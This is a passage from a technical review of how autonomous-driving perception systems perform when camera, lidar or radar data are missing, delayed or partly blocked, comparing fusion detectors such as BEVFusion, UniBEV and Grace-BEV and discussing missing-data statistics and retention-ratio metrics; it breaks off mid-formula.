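Sensor inputs are *missing at random* if the chance of losing them depends only on information in the remaining data. For example, a detector may skip some lidar scans in crowded streets because it needs more time there, while the cameras still record the crowd. Although these losses are not random in the everyday sense, an analyst can use the images to find equally crowded moments with complete data and compare them with the moments when scans were skipped.

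If the chance of loss depends on what the lost reading would have contained, the data are *missing not at random*. A camera facing a low sun saturates because the scene is too bright, so the brightness it fails to measure causes the failure. Whether a loss belongs to this case or the previous one depends on what else the vehicle logs. If the log contains the time, position and heading, an analyst can calculate when the sun was in front of the camera and correct for at least some of the effect.

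When data are missing completely at random, the moments with complete data are a fair sample of all the scenes the car drove through. The score on those moments is then a good estimate of how well the system would perform *if no sensor ever failed*. It can overstate performance in operation because, when a sensor does fail, the car still has to detect objects without the missing data.

Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from measurements such as age and blood values, some of which are often missing. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, they simulated 100,000 patients for building models and another 100,000 for testing them. They deleted one of two measurements for 10, 20 or 50% of the patients, using several rules for which patients lost it. They then compared the accuracy measured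 by each testing method with the accuracy doctors would get when using the model.

If doctors used a model only for patients with every measurement, testing it on patients with complete data gave the correct accuracy when data were missing completely at random, and a slightly wrong one when data were missing at random. If doctors also used the model for patients with missing measurements, the same test gave a biased estimate even when data were missing completely at random. This was true for all four ways of handling a missing value that the researchers considered, such as filling in the average or switching to a model that doesn't need it.

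Tsvetanova and colleagues also used the records of 6,600 lung operations, 1,208 of which lacked a measurement of lung function. For three of the four methods, accuracy measured on complete cases differed considerably from accuracy in use. Filling in averages was the exception in some comparisons. They recommend handling missing data in a test exactly as the model will in practice. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) had already recommended this, and suggested that the difference between accuracy with and without missing data may also be worth reporting.

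These models were simple regressions with a handful of inputs, so their results are no guide to the size of the effect in a neural network fed by cameras and lidar. The same reasoning applies, though, because it concerns only which cases a test includes. Missing inputs are arguably a worse problem for cars than for doctors, because a doctor can often order the missing blood test and wait for the result, while a car on a motorway needs an estimate immediately.

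### Harder scenes and lost inputs

The two ways in which incomplete moments differ from complete ones can be written separately. Let $r^*$ be the recall that the system would have had at the incomplete moments if every sensor had delivered its data. Then

$$r_c - r_i = (r_c - r^*) + (r^* - r_i)$$

The first bracket is the effect of harder scenes, and the second is the effect of the lost input. Suppose the outages in the twelve-sensor example happen mostly in fog. Recall might be 95% at complete moments, 80% in the foggy scenes with every sensor working, and 60% in those same scenes with a sensor missing. Fog then accounts for 15 points of the 35-point drop, and the missing sensor accounts for the other 20. When data are missing completely at random, the first bracket is zero on average, but the second remains.

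Nobody can measure $r^*$ directly, because the missing data never existed. Instead, researchers usually take complete recordings, delete one sensor's data and run the detector again. The scenes stay the same, so this measures only the effect of the lost input. If most of the recordings are from clear weather, the test might show recall falling from 95% to 75%. Multiplying those 20 points by the 5.8% of incomplete moments gives an overstatement of 1.2 percentage points, but the true value in this example is 2.0.

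Even the 20 points may not apply in fog. Deleting the lidar data in clear weather leaves the detector with clear camera images. If the lidar fails in fog, the camera images are foggy too, which would make losing the lidar more harmful. But the fog may already have made the lidar data so poor that losing them matters less. Without recordings from fog, it is hard to predict whether the effect would be larger or smaller than 20 points.

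*FreeOcc* (2026) tests six models on nuScenes in this controlled way, first with ideal inputs and then with severe timestamp errors and 30% of the earlier frames removed. The models forecast which small cubes of space around a car will contain something, and recall is the share of occupied cubes that the forecast includes.

| Model | Recall, ideal inputs | Recall, degraded inputs | Difference (percentage points) |
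|---|---|---|---|
| OccWorld | 40.2% | 28.5% | 11.7 |
| 4D-Occ | 31.8% | 21.0% | 10.8 |
| ViDAR | 29.8% | 19.5% | 10.3 |
| FreeOcc-D | 49.4% | 46.5% | 2.9 |
| FreeOcc-G | 42.5% | 39.0% | 3.5 |
| FreeOcc-E | 45.5% | 42.0% | 3.5 |

The three earlier models show large losses from missing frames and wrong timestamps combined, and none of the loss comes from harder scenes. The three versions of FreeOcc lose much less, but their developers had trained them on both faults, so it is unclear how well they would tolerate other faults.

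The damaged drone recording is a rough check in the opposite direction, because its gaps were real. CoHelix scored 41 percentage points lower on it than on the intact recordings, though a harder scene could explain some of that. The researchers numbered their recordings by how much the camera moved, and the damaged one was at level 4, filmed from two metres. From the same distance, CoHelix scored 81% at level 3 and 46% at level 5. The midpoint of those scores, 63.5%, is close to its overall average of 63%. So the camera's movement probably explains little of the drop, and the gaps, though very short, probably explain most of it. This is suggestive at best, because only one recording was damaged.

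### When complete data are the right test

The main reason to keep gaps out of a benchmark is to make scores comparable. If two teams test their detectors on recordings with different losses, a better score may reflect a better detector or an easier recording. The infilled file in *Boreas Road Trip* gives everyone the same uninterrupted input, and a researcher who wants to study gaps can give everyone the same raw file.

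Outage rates also depend heavily on hardware and software. For example, the racing team lost far fewer lidar frames after it replaced its computer and revised its software. A benchmark built from the first season's data would have penalised every detector for outages on a computer the team no longer used. It is arguably more useful to publish $r_c$ from clean data and let each operator combine it with the outage rate of its own vehicles, but this only works if someone also measures $r_i$.

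The correct answer can also be hard to establish. The nuScenes labels depend on lidar and radar points, so a keyframe without lidar would be harder to label as well as harder for the detector. *Boreas Road Trip* leaves its city route out of the localisation results for a similar reason. Reference positions there could differ by up to 80 centimetres between drives, far more than the error expected from the algorithms, so scores on that route would have mostly measured errors in the reference.

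These arguments support using complete data to compare detectors, but they give much weaker support for treating the resulting score as an estimate of safety on the road. Even the comparison can mislead, because detectors can change rank as more frames go missing.

The formula gives zero overstatement if recall is the same at complete and incomplete moments, for instance because another camera covers the same part of the street. It also gives zero if every outage happens while the system has no estimate to deliver. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) cuts off the start and end of each recording because its sensors took different times to start and stop. If the car was parked and nothing depended on its perception, those moments weren't scheduled, and removing them is correct.

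Whether it is appropriate to exclude data depends on what the system will be used for. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes removing about 30% of timestamps, including start-up periods and final parking manoeuvres, to keep only driving on the chosen routes. This is reasonable for a study of those routes, but for a car that parks itself, it would hide any sensor losses during a manoeuvre close to pedestrians.

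A slow robot may be able to stop safely whenever sensor data is missing. If it does, its recall on complete data is close to its recall while moving. The same is true of a clinical model that doctors use only when they have every measurement. The missing data instead makes the robot stand still more often.

A complete-data score can also be too low. Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 nuScenes scenes, about five and a half hours in total, by hand from 15 hours of driving because they were "interesting". Ordinary driving probably contains more empty road. If outages on the twelve-sensor car happened mainly on empty roads, and recall there were 98% despite the missing frame, recall in operation would be 95.2%, slightly above the 95% on complete data.

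## How much accuracy is lost when a whole sensor is missing, and how much can be recovered?

To measure how much accuracy detectors lose without a whole sensor, researchers have deleted that sensor's data from complete recordings. They have mostly done this with cameras and lidar, and they report mAP or NDS instead of recall.

Losing the lidar reduces accuracy far more than losing the cameras. Without cameras, recent detectors lose roughly 5 to 20% of their mAP. Without lidar, many detect nothing, even though all six cameras still work. The better of the redesigned detectors keep about half of their mAP without lidar, and the highest reported share is two thirds.

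### The first tests

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, wrote software that alters driving recordings to imitate sensor faults, including a complete loss of lidar. They tested three detectors that combine cameras and lidar, one that uses only lidar, and one that uses only cameras. The table gives their mAP on nuScenes.

| Detector | Sensors | All data | No lidar | Only the front camera left |
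|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointAugmenting | both | 46.9% | 0% | 31.6% |
| MVX-Net | both | 61.0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| TransFusion | both | 66.9% | 0% | 64.4% |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 56.8% | 0% | unaffected |
| DETR3D | cameras | 34.9% | unaffected | 3.3% |

DETR3D scored 34.9% using only images, so the images contain enough information to find many of the objects. The three detectors that combine sensors found none of the objects from the same images. They also scored zero without lidar on the Waymo Open Dataset, another large collection of driving recordings.

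TransFusion's accuracy barely fell when it lost five of its six cameras. Yu and colleagues suspect that it made little use of them, since adding cameras had raised its NDS by only 1.5 points. A detector can therefore tolerate the loss of a sensor simply because that sensor had added little to its accuracy.

In another test, the lidar kept running, but each object had a 50% chance of losing all its laser points. The mAP of CenterPoint, which uses no camera images, fell by half, from 56.8% to 28.4%. TransFusion, which also uses them, fell by nearly half, from 66.9% to 34.6%, even though the objects were still visible in its images.

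The loss also depends on the dataset. With only the front camera remaining, MVX-Net lost 71% of its mAP on nuScenes but 9% on Waymo.

Yu and colleagues propose that a detector that loses one sensor should at least match a detector built for the remaining sensor alone. If it can't, they argue, engineers should run a separate detector for each sensor and merge the detectors' lists of objects.

### Detectors built for missing sensors

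BEVFusion stacks a camera map and a lidar map, so its later layers are built to process both. MetaBEV (Ge et al., 2023) starts from a grid with one learned query per cell, and each query gathers information from whichever maps are available. During training, the detector receives camera data, lidar data or both, chosen at random, a technique called modality dropout.

The same trained network scored 69.2% NDS without cameras and 42.6% without lidar. Ge and colleagues report that the score without lidar was 35.5 points higher than BEVFusion's, which implies that BEVFusion scored about 7%. They also tested six partial faults, such as missing lidar beams.

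Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023), in *UniBEV*, changed how the detector combines the maps. When a detector stacks maps and one is missing, it has to fill the gap with placeholder values, usually zeros. UniBEV takes a weighted average instead. For each channel $i$ (one of the numbers that describe a grid cell), the combined feature is

$$F_i = w_i\,F_i^{\text{camera}} + (1 - w_i)\,F_i^{\text{lidar}}$$

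The network learns the weight $w_i$ during training. If the lidar is missing, the camera feature gets a weight of 1, so the later layers never receive placeholder zeros. UniBEV also uses the same kind of network to build the camera and lidar maps, to make them resemble each other.

Wang and colleagues retrained BEVFusion and MetaBEV with modality dropout to compare them with UniBEV. For reference, they also trained each half of UniBEV as a single-sensor detector. The table shows mAP.

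| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 58.7% | 49.1% | 22.6% |
| MetaBEV | 62.5% | 57.8% | 25.9% |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| Single-sensor versions of UniBEV | – | 57.8% | 36.9% |

UniBEV meets the minimum standard when the cameras are missing but falls two points short of it when the lidar is missing. The comparison may be unfair to MetaBEV because its code was not public and Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the detector from the published description. Their version scored 33.6% NDS without lidar, nine points less than Ge and colleagues reported. They also trained all the detectors without data augmentation (artificially varied training examples), which generally lowered the scores.

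Later benchmarks covered a wider range of faults. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tested five detectors on ten kinds of corrupted data, including data corrupted by misaligned sensors or bad weather. In *MSC-Bench*, Hao, Liu and colleagues tested six detectors on 16 kinds of fault. They switched off two, four or five of the six cameras. They never switched off the whole lidar, but removed 8, 16 or 20 of its 32 beams, or a share of its returns. Some of their tests combined a camera fault with a lidar fault.

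In MSC-Bench, IS-Fusion was the most accurate detector on clean data but was less robust than CMT. IS-Fusion had a clean NDS of 74.0% and kept 62.1% of it on average under the benchmark's faults. CMT had a clean NDS of 72.9% and kept 67.2%.

BEVFusion kept 30.25% of its NDS when lidar beams were missing, and exactly the same share when cameras were missing as well. This is hard to believe, because losing cameras alone lowered its NDS by more than a third. The identical figures may come from an error in the test.

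### Why an empty lidar input disables the cameras

In ordinary training, every example contains both camera images and lidar points. Lidar measures distance directly, so the network can reduce its errors fastest by relying on it, and the camera features only need to refine the result. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) calls this modality dominance.

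A much simplified, invented detector shows how this can lead to a score of zero. For each grid cell, it receives one lidar feature $L$ and one camera feature $C$, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that training leads it to the following rule, where a positive result means that the cell contains an object:

$$s = 2L + 0.5C - 1.5$$

When both sensors register a pedestrian clearly ($L = 1$, $C = 1$), $s = 1$ and the detector finds her. If the lidar fails and the software fills in zeros, $s$ drops to $-1$ for the same pedestrian. The camera feature is unchanged, but it can never reach the threshold alone. In training, $L = 0$ reliably meant an empty cell, so the detector now classifies every cell as empty.

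A real network has many layers after the point where it combines the maps. An empty lidar map gives the first of these layers a combination of values that never occurred in training, and its distorted output goes to the next layer. The camera features were usable before they were combined with the lidar map, but later layers can no longer separate them out. Some detectors also use lidar measurements to decide where on the grid the image features belong, which is a further weakness.

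Modality dropout adds training examples in which $L = 0$ and there is an object. The invented detector might then arrive at a different rule:

$$s = L + C - 0.5$$

Without lidar, the pedestrian now gets $s = 0.5$, and the detector finds her. But camera features spread along the line of sight, so an empty cell behind her might have $C = 0.7$. The new rule gives that cell $s = 0.2$, which is a false detection, even when a working lidar shows the cell is empty. The original rule would have rejected it. Any single fixed rule is a compromise between these two cases, so the detector would do better with separate rules for working and missing lidar.

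### Grace-BEV

Grace-BEV is an add-on for existing detectors that combine data from their sensors on an overhead grid. Zhang and colleagues designed it to adapt a detector's calculations to the state of its lidar.

In Grace-BEV, image features reach the grid by two paths. One path uses lidar measurements to help place them, and the other uses only the images. A small network, the router, takes the average and the maximum of each lidar feature over the whole grid and converts them into a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This number sets the mixture of the two camera maps:

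$$F_{\text{image}} = \alpha\,F_{\text{lidar-guided}} + (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{camera-only}}$$

The detector then stacks this mixture with the lidar's own map. Before the stack reaches the detection layers, a gate multiplies each value in it by a weight between 0 and 1, calculated from the stack. The gate can reduce the influence of an empty or corrupted lidar map. Its weights can vary across the frame, whereas the router selects one mixture for the whole frame.

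Training has three stages. First, the researchers start the camera-only path from a camera detector they have already trained, and train it for one more pass through the data without lidar. They then freeze the networks that extract features and train only the router and the gate for three passes. Half of the examples in this stage have data from both sensors, a quarter from cameras only and a quarter from lidar only. Finally, they train the whole detector for another three passes with the same proportions.

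Zhang and colleagues added Grace-BEV to three detectors. BEVFusion-MIT is the detector by Liu and colleagues described earlier, BEVFusion-AD is a separate design also called BEVFusion, and GraphBEV uses a similar grid. The table gives mAP on nuScenes.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| with Grace-BEV | 68.3% | 32.8% | 63.6% |
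| BEVFusion-AD | 68.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| with Grace-BEV | 69.2% | 34.7% | 65.7% |
| GraphBEV | 68.9% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| with Grace-BEV | 69.3% | 34.2% | 64.2% |

Detectors that combine sensors typically score near zero without lidar if they have no special preparation for a missing sensor. Zhang and colleagues tested seven such detectors, and all scored 0.1% or less. Grace-BEV raised these scores to about 33 to 35%. It adds only 1.2 million parameters to each detector, and on BEVFusion-MIT it increased processing time per frame from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

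With Grace-BEV, BEVFusion-MIT scored 32.8%, almost the same as the 32.6% that the camera-only detector from the first stage of training scored with its own detection layers. It therefore meets the minimum standard that Yu and colleagues proposed, but it probably can't improve much without a better camera network.

MEFormer, which combines the sensors with a different kind of network, scored higher than Grace-BEV in the comparison, reaching 41.0% without lidar and 70.5% with both sensors. It has about twice as many parameters as BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV.

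Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of BEVFusion-MIT with only some of the new parts. The models in the first two rows of the table below have the original architecture and differ only in their training.

| Version of BEVFusion-MIT | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Modality dropout only | 56.1% | 12.1% | 44.1% |
| Dropout and gate | 67.5% | 15.5% | 57.8% |
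| Dropout and router | 67.2% | 28.5% | 56.0% |
| Dropout, router and gate | 68.3% | 32.8% | 63.6% |

Dropout alone recovers little and makes the detector much worse whenever the lidar is working. This fits the explanation that any single fixed rule is a compromise. When lidar is missing, most of the recovery comes with the router, which can use a camera map that doesn't depend on lidar. The gate makes the larger difference when the cameras are missing.

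The camera-only path also needs good pretraining. When its training started from scratch instead of from an existing camera detector, mAP without lidar was only 17.6%.

Accuracy also depends on how often each sensor is dropped during training. The detector performed poorly without a sensor that had always been present in training. When lidar was never dropped in training, mAP without lidar was 5.2%, even though the detector had a camera-only path. When cameras were never dropped, mAP without cameras was 34.8%, far below the original detector's 56.2%.

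It is less clear how the router achieves its result. On average, $\alpha$ fell from 0.81 with complete data to about 0.49 without lidar, so nearly half of the camera map still came from the lidar-guided path. An empty lidar input looks the same in every frame, so the router should produce the same $\alpha$ each time, and a fixed value of 0.5 should work about as well. But when Zhang and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.5, mAP without lidar was only 24.1%, compared with 32.8% with the router and 31.6% with the camera-only path alone. These figures seem inconsistent, unless the average of 0.49 comes from a different test. The inconsistency does not undermine the main result, since the camera-only path alone accounts for nearly all of the recovery.

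### Simpler and larger alternatives

In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) made a simpler change to BEVFusion. Their detector takes the plain average of the two maps when both are present, and otherwise uses the one that is left. The same later layers handle all three cases. During training, each example appears once with both sensors, once with only lidar and once with only cameras.

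Without cameras, SB-BEVFusion scored 64.5% mAP, compared with 56.4% for BEVFusion. Without lidar, it scored 20.0%, compared with 1.1%. The recovery without lidar was much weaker than Grace-BEV or UniBEV achieved, possibly because Essl and colleagues froze the camera network, which had been trained only to assist lidar. Grace-BEV scored 17.6% without a prepared camera network, which is consistent with this explanation, although the two set-ups differ in other respects.

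Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, report a much higher score without lidar. Their detector uses state-space models, networks that process a sequence step by step and carry forward a compressed summary of earlier steps. It uses eight consecutive frames and adjusts each sensor's weight in every grid cell according to signs of reliability, such as the density of laser points. Training includes modality dropout with a probability of 15%.

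With both sensors, MambaFusion scored 74.9% mAP. Narayanan and colleagues report that it keeps 85.2% of this without cameras and 67.3% without lidar, which implies mAPs of about 63.8% and 50.4%. The eight frames may help when lidar is missing, because a sequence of images from a moving car contains distance information that a single image lacks.

The figure for missing lidar needs some caution, partly because it appears only as a percentage in the caption of a supplementary chart, without a table of results. It also implies that MambaFusion scored higher with no lidar at all than in a separate test where the lidar lost part of its field of view, which gave an mAP of 46.0%. Incomplete lidar data could mislead the detector more than an empty input does, but all three detectors with Grace-BEV did better with a limited field of view than with no lidar, as one would expect.

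### What a retention ratio can hide

The 85.2% and 67.3% for MambaFusion are retention ratios. A retention ratio is the score with a sensor missing divided by the score with all sensors present:

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{missing}}}{S_{\text{complete}}}$$

The table compares the main designs by mAP. The two scores marked "about" are calculated from the retention ratios.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | Ratio | No cameras | Ratio |
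|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9% | 0.0% | 0% | 56.2% | 84% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 20.0% | 30% | 64.5% | 96% |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3% | 32.8% | 48% | 63.6% | 93% |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 35.0% | 55% | 58.2% | 91% |
| MEFormer | 70.5% | 41.0% | 58% | 62.1% | 88% |
| MambaFusion | 74.9% | about 50.4% | 67% | about 63.8% | 85% |

These results come from several research groups with different training methods and camera networks, so small differences between rows mean little.

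Benchmarks with many faults average the ratio. For $N$ kinds of fault at three levels of severity, the average is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{f=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\frac{S_{f,l}}{S_{\text{complete}}}$$

Essl and colleagues call this the mean resistance ability, and Hao and colleagues call it the mean resilience score. Yu and colleagues use a similar ratio of average scores. Narayanan and colleagues report the relative corruption error, which is the share lost instead of the share kept. MambaFusion's average mAP under the faults in their test was 68.5%, so its error is

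$$\frac{74.9 - 68.5}{74.9} \approx 8.5\%$$

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a good detector, as two invented detectors show.

| | Complete data | No lidar | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40% | 32% | 80% |
| Detector B | 70% | 42% | 60% |

Detector A has the better ratio, but B is more accurate in both conditions, so B is the better choice for a car. A team could even improve its ratio by making its detector worse on complete data.

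In published results, the relative loss from a fault doesn't reliably indicate how accurate a detector remains. In the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, the lidar detectors CenterPoint and PointPillars have similar relative corruption errors, 16.0% and 17.0%, but their average mAPs under the faults are 49.8% and 23.0%. MambaFusion and SB-BEVFusion score about the same without cameras, but MambaFusion's ratio of that score to its score with all sensors is 11 points lower because it gains more from working cameras.

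The share of mAP that a detector keeps also can't be compared with the share of NDS it keeps. Without lidar, BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV keeps 48% of its mAP but 56% of its NDS. One reason for the gap is that the error terms in NDS cover only the objects the detector found.

Hao and colleagues also report a score that doesn't depend on a detector's own accuracy on complete data. They divide the detector's total score under a fault by BEVFusion's total under the same fault and subtract 1, so a positive result means the detector is more accurate than BEVFusion under that fault. The drawback is that every result depends on BEVFusion's accuracy under that fault.

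### How often each sensor is missing

Giving a detector a single score requires choosing how much weight to give each combination of available sensors. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Semantic Segmentation Under Sensor Failures* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) builds this choice into its benchmark for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. The benchmark tests networks with modalities missing entirely, missing at random or full of noise.

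For missing modalities, Liao and colleagues calculate two kinds of average. In one, every damaged combination of sensors is equally likely. In the other, each sensor fails independently with a given probability. If $P_k$ is the probability of pattern $k$ and $S_k$ is the score under that pattern, the expected score is

$$S = \sum_k P_k\,S_k$$

The choice of weights can change which detector looks better. Suppose two sensors are each missing 1% of the time, independently. Both then work 98.01% of the time, each works alone 0.99% of the time, and neither works 0.01% of the time. The table shows the mAPs of two detectors averaged with these weights. It also shows the plain average over the three patterns with at least one working sensor, which Wang and colleagues use.

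| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only | Plain average | Each sensor missing 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.0% | 50.6% | 66.9% |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 58.2% | 35.0% | 52.5% | 63.8% |

UniBEV has the higher plain average, but SB-BEVFusion would score higher over a whole drive unless each sensor were missing more than about 27% of the time. This threshold is approximate because a drive's mAP is not an average of separate mAPs.

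The weighted score predicts average accuracy better, but performance during an outage barely affects it. A car that has just lost its lidar on a busy street would be better off with UniBEV, however rarely this happens. It is therefore useful to publish the score for each pattern as well as any average.

### The cost on complete data

If a detector has to work without one of its sensors, it might become less accurate when it has them all. Modality dropout on its own can have this effect. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it cost BEVFusion-MIT 10.8 points of mAP on complete data and gained 12.1 points without lidar. Counting only these two situations, and treating mAP as a simple average, the lidar would have to be missing for a share $q$ of the time such that

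$$12.1\,q > 10.8\,(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q > 47\%$$

No sensible vehicle loses its lidar that often. Dropout also made this detector worse without cameras, so it was a bad bargain.

Yu and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy on complete nuScenes data when they trained MVX-Net on a mixture of clean and faulty data. Its mAP fell from 61.0% to 59.4%. Its average mAP under camera faults rose from 44.3% to 49.1%, but under lidar faults, its main weakness, the average fell slightly, from 26.4% to 24.6%.

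The redesigned detectors suggest that robustness to a missing sensor need not reduce accuracy when both sensors are present. In tests with both sensors, Grace-BEV improved the mAP of its three host detectors by 0.4 to 1.4 points. SB-BEVFusion gained 0.5 points of mAP over BEVFusion but lost 0.6 points of NDS. Differences this small could arise by chance between training runs, so the evidence that the redesigns improve accuracy is weaker.

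### Deleted data and real failures

Deleting data from recordings in which every sensor worked leaves out several things that happen when a sensor fails on the road.

The tests in this section usually remove the sensor from every frame, so the scores apply to a permanent loss. A car whose lidar has just failed may still have a recent estimate of where objects were, and that estimate becomes less useful as the outage continues. The tests do not measure how much the estimate helps or how quickly it becomes less useful.

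The simulated loss is also unusually simple, because the sensor's data disappears completely. Zhang and colleagues replaced missing lidar data with an empty set of laser points and missing camera images with black ones, both in training and in the tests. A failing sensor may instead deliver old, partial or garbled data. UniBEV and SB-BEVFusion can also leave a missing sensor out of the average only if it has been identified as missing. The car's software has to detect this on the road, whereas the researcher already knows it in a test.

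The detectors compared here use only cameras and lidar, so the tests don't measure how much a working radar would help when another sensor fails.

Finally, the remaining sensor may also be working poorly, as in the earlier example of a lidar that fails in fog. Zhang and colleagues tested the camera-only detector DETR3D on simulated night scenes. Its mAP fell from 34.3% on the original recordings to 21.5% in the mildest version of night and 2.0% in the darkest. The 33 to 35% that Grace-BEV recovers without lidar is an average over the original recordings, so it would probably recover much less if a car lost its lidar on a dark road.

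## What happens when a sensor is partly blocked or its data arrive late?

Software that only checks whether a frame has arrived will accept an image from a muddy lens. It will also accept a late lidar frame, which accurately shows where things were a moment ago. The detector then uses both as normal input.

Wrong data can cause more errors than missing data. The invented detector in the previous section used the rule $s = 2L + 0.5C - 1.5$, where a positive result means that a grid cell contains an object. Suppose a cyclist has moved into the next cell since the lidar took its frame. In the old cell, $L = 1$ and $C = 0$, so $s = 0.5$ and the detector reports a cyclist who is no longer there. In the new cell, $L = 0$ and $C = 1$, so $s = -1$ and the detector misses the cyclist. Without lidar data, it would have made only the second error.

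In published tests of partial blockage, BEVFusion did better with hazy images or thinned-out lidar data than with no data from the affected sensor. But a detector from Zoox did far worse with late images than with no images.

### Simulated dirt and missing points

Researchers mostly use software to add dirt to clean recordings. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) explains that a car in real traffic can't record the same image both clean and soiled.

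Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) present Occluded nuScenes in *Descriptor*. The dataset adds simulated faults to the nuScenes recordings for all three kinds of sensor and keeps the original labels.

| Sensor | Fault | What the software does | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt | pastes on patches, more strongly in bright areas | opacity 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Camera | Water | smears the image and overlays droplets | opacity 0.1 to 0.3 |
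| Camera | Haze | blurs areas shaped like real soiling | blur filters 15 to 251 pixels wide |
| Camera | Scratches | overlays scratch patterns | varies by pattern |
| Lidar | Random loss | deletes points anywhere with equal probability | 0 to 99% |
| Lidar | Blocked side | deletes all points in front, behind, left or right | one side |
| Lidar | Blocked angle | deletes all points in a sector | 30, 60 or 90 degrees, for example |
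| Radar | Failed unit | removes one of the five radars at random in each frame | one radar |
| Radar | Random loss | deletes returns from one radar | 0 to 99% |
| Radar | Noise | shifts each return by a random amount | standard deviation 0.1 to 2 metres |

The haze shapes come from *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset recorded with fisheye cameras on the outside of cars. These cameras get dirty more easily than a front camera behind the windscreen.

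Kumar and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images, to measure how much each camera fault changes an image. Dirt lowered the index by 0.43 at the lightest setting and 0.88 at the heaviest. Water lowered it by 0.28 to 0.45, and the haze by 0.074.

### Accuracy with a partly blocked sensor

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested the detector on haze and on random loss of lidar points, without retraining it. With cameras alone, moderate haze reduced mAP from 35.6% to 20.9%, a relative loss of 41%. With a working lidar as well, mAP fell only from 68.5% to 65.7%.

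If the haze was about as strong as in Occluded nuScenes, a fault that barely changes the similarity index can reduce a camera-only detector's mAP by two fifths, so the index is a poor measure of how harmful a fault is.

The next table shows mAP as the software removed more lidar points.

| Lidar points removed | 0% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 64.7% | 62.6% | 56.9% | 54.7% | 48.1% | 34.1% |
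| Lidar and clean cameras | 68.5% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 59.1% | 50.1% |

The lidar-only version was fairly stable up to 60% removal, where it had lost 12% of its mAP, but it declined sharply beyond 70%. This is partly because removal is measured as a share of the original points, so going from 80% to 90% removes half of the points that are left, while going from 0% to 10% removes only a tenth. But the loss from each halving also grew. Going from 40% of the points to 20% lowered mAP by 8.9 percentage points, and going from 20% to 10% lowered it by 14.0.

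Detection worsens first for distant objects because they have few lidar points to begin with. With 90% of points removed, a nuScenes object three metres away could still have about 1,200, while one at 80 metres would have ten at most. Kumar and colleagues show an object that the lidar-only version missed at first and detected five frames later, when the object was closer.

With 90% of the lidar points gone, lidar and cameras together scored 50.1%, compared with 34.1% for lidar alone and 35.6% for cameras alone. This is surprising because BEVFusion scored zero in Zhang and colleagues' tests with clean cameras and no lidar. A tenth of the points is apparently enough to keep the camera features usable, perhaps because a sparse lidar map still resembles the ones in training and an empty map doesn't.

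BEVFusion did better with hazy camera images than with none, scoring 65.7% compared with about 56% in other groups' tests without cameras. The comparison is rough because the training and software differed, but it suggests that a system should keep using a mildly degraded camera frame.

A working radar also helps when cameras are blocked. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) tested SimpleBEV, a network that marks which cells of the overhead grid contain vehicles. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the marked and true cells divided by the total area they cover. With clean cameras alone, SimpleBEV scored 47.4%. Blocking the cameras lowered the score from 55.7% to 49.6% when the network also used radar, and from 60.8% to 57.3% when it also used lidar.

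A University of Limerick comparison of network designs, *Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception* (2025), reports these scores with blocked cameras:

| Model | Vehicle IoU | Map IoU (mean over classes) |
|---|---|---|
| BEVCar | 45.6% | 53.6% |
| MMTraP | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| CVT | 36.0% | 46.6% |

The study concludes that transformer networks, which learn which parts of their input to combine, withstand damaged data better than designs based on fixed geometry. It also finds that backward projection seems more resilient than forward projection. Forward projection, which BEVFusion uses, places image features on the grid by estimated distance. In backward projection, the network starts from a grid cell and looks up the matching part of the image. A plausible reason is that blurred pixels lead to bad distance estimates, which put features in the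 wrong cells in forward projection.

BEVCar's lead is statistically significant, but scores with blocked cameras must be compared with scores from unblocked cameras to show which model's performance fell the least. BEVCar also uses radar, so its design may not account for the whole lead.

The results also vary with the set-up. Kumar and colleagues' description of Occluded nuScenes gives BEVCar a map score of 60.1% under occlusion, not 53.6%. It also reports that BEVFusion's mAP fell from 56.6% to 48.6%, a relative loss of 14%, whereas the dedicated study found losses of 4% with hazy cameras and 27% with badly thinned lidar data. A figure for "accuracy under occlusion" therefore means little unless the exact fault is specified.

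### How realistic the simulated faults are

The haze in the BEVFusion study is a mild and slightly artificial form of dirt. If $I$ is the original image, $M$ is a mask with 1 at blocked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $G$ is a blurring filter, the damaged image is

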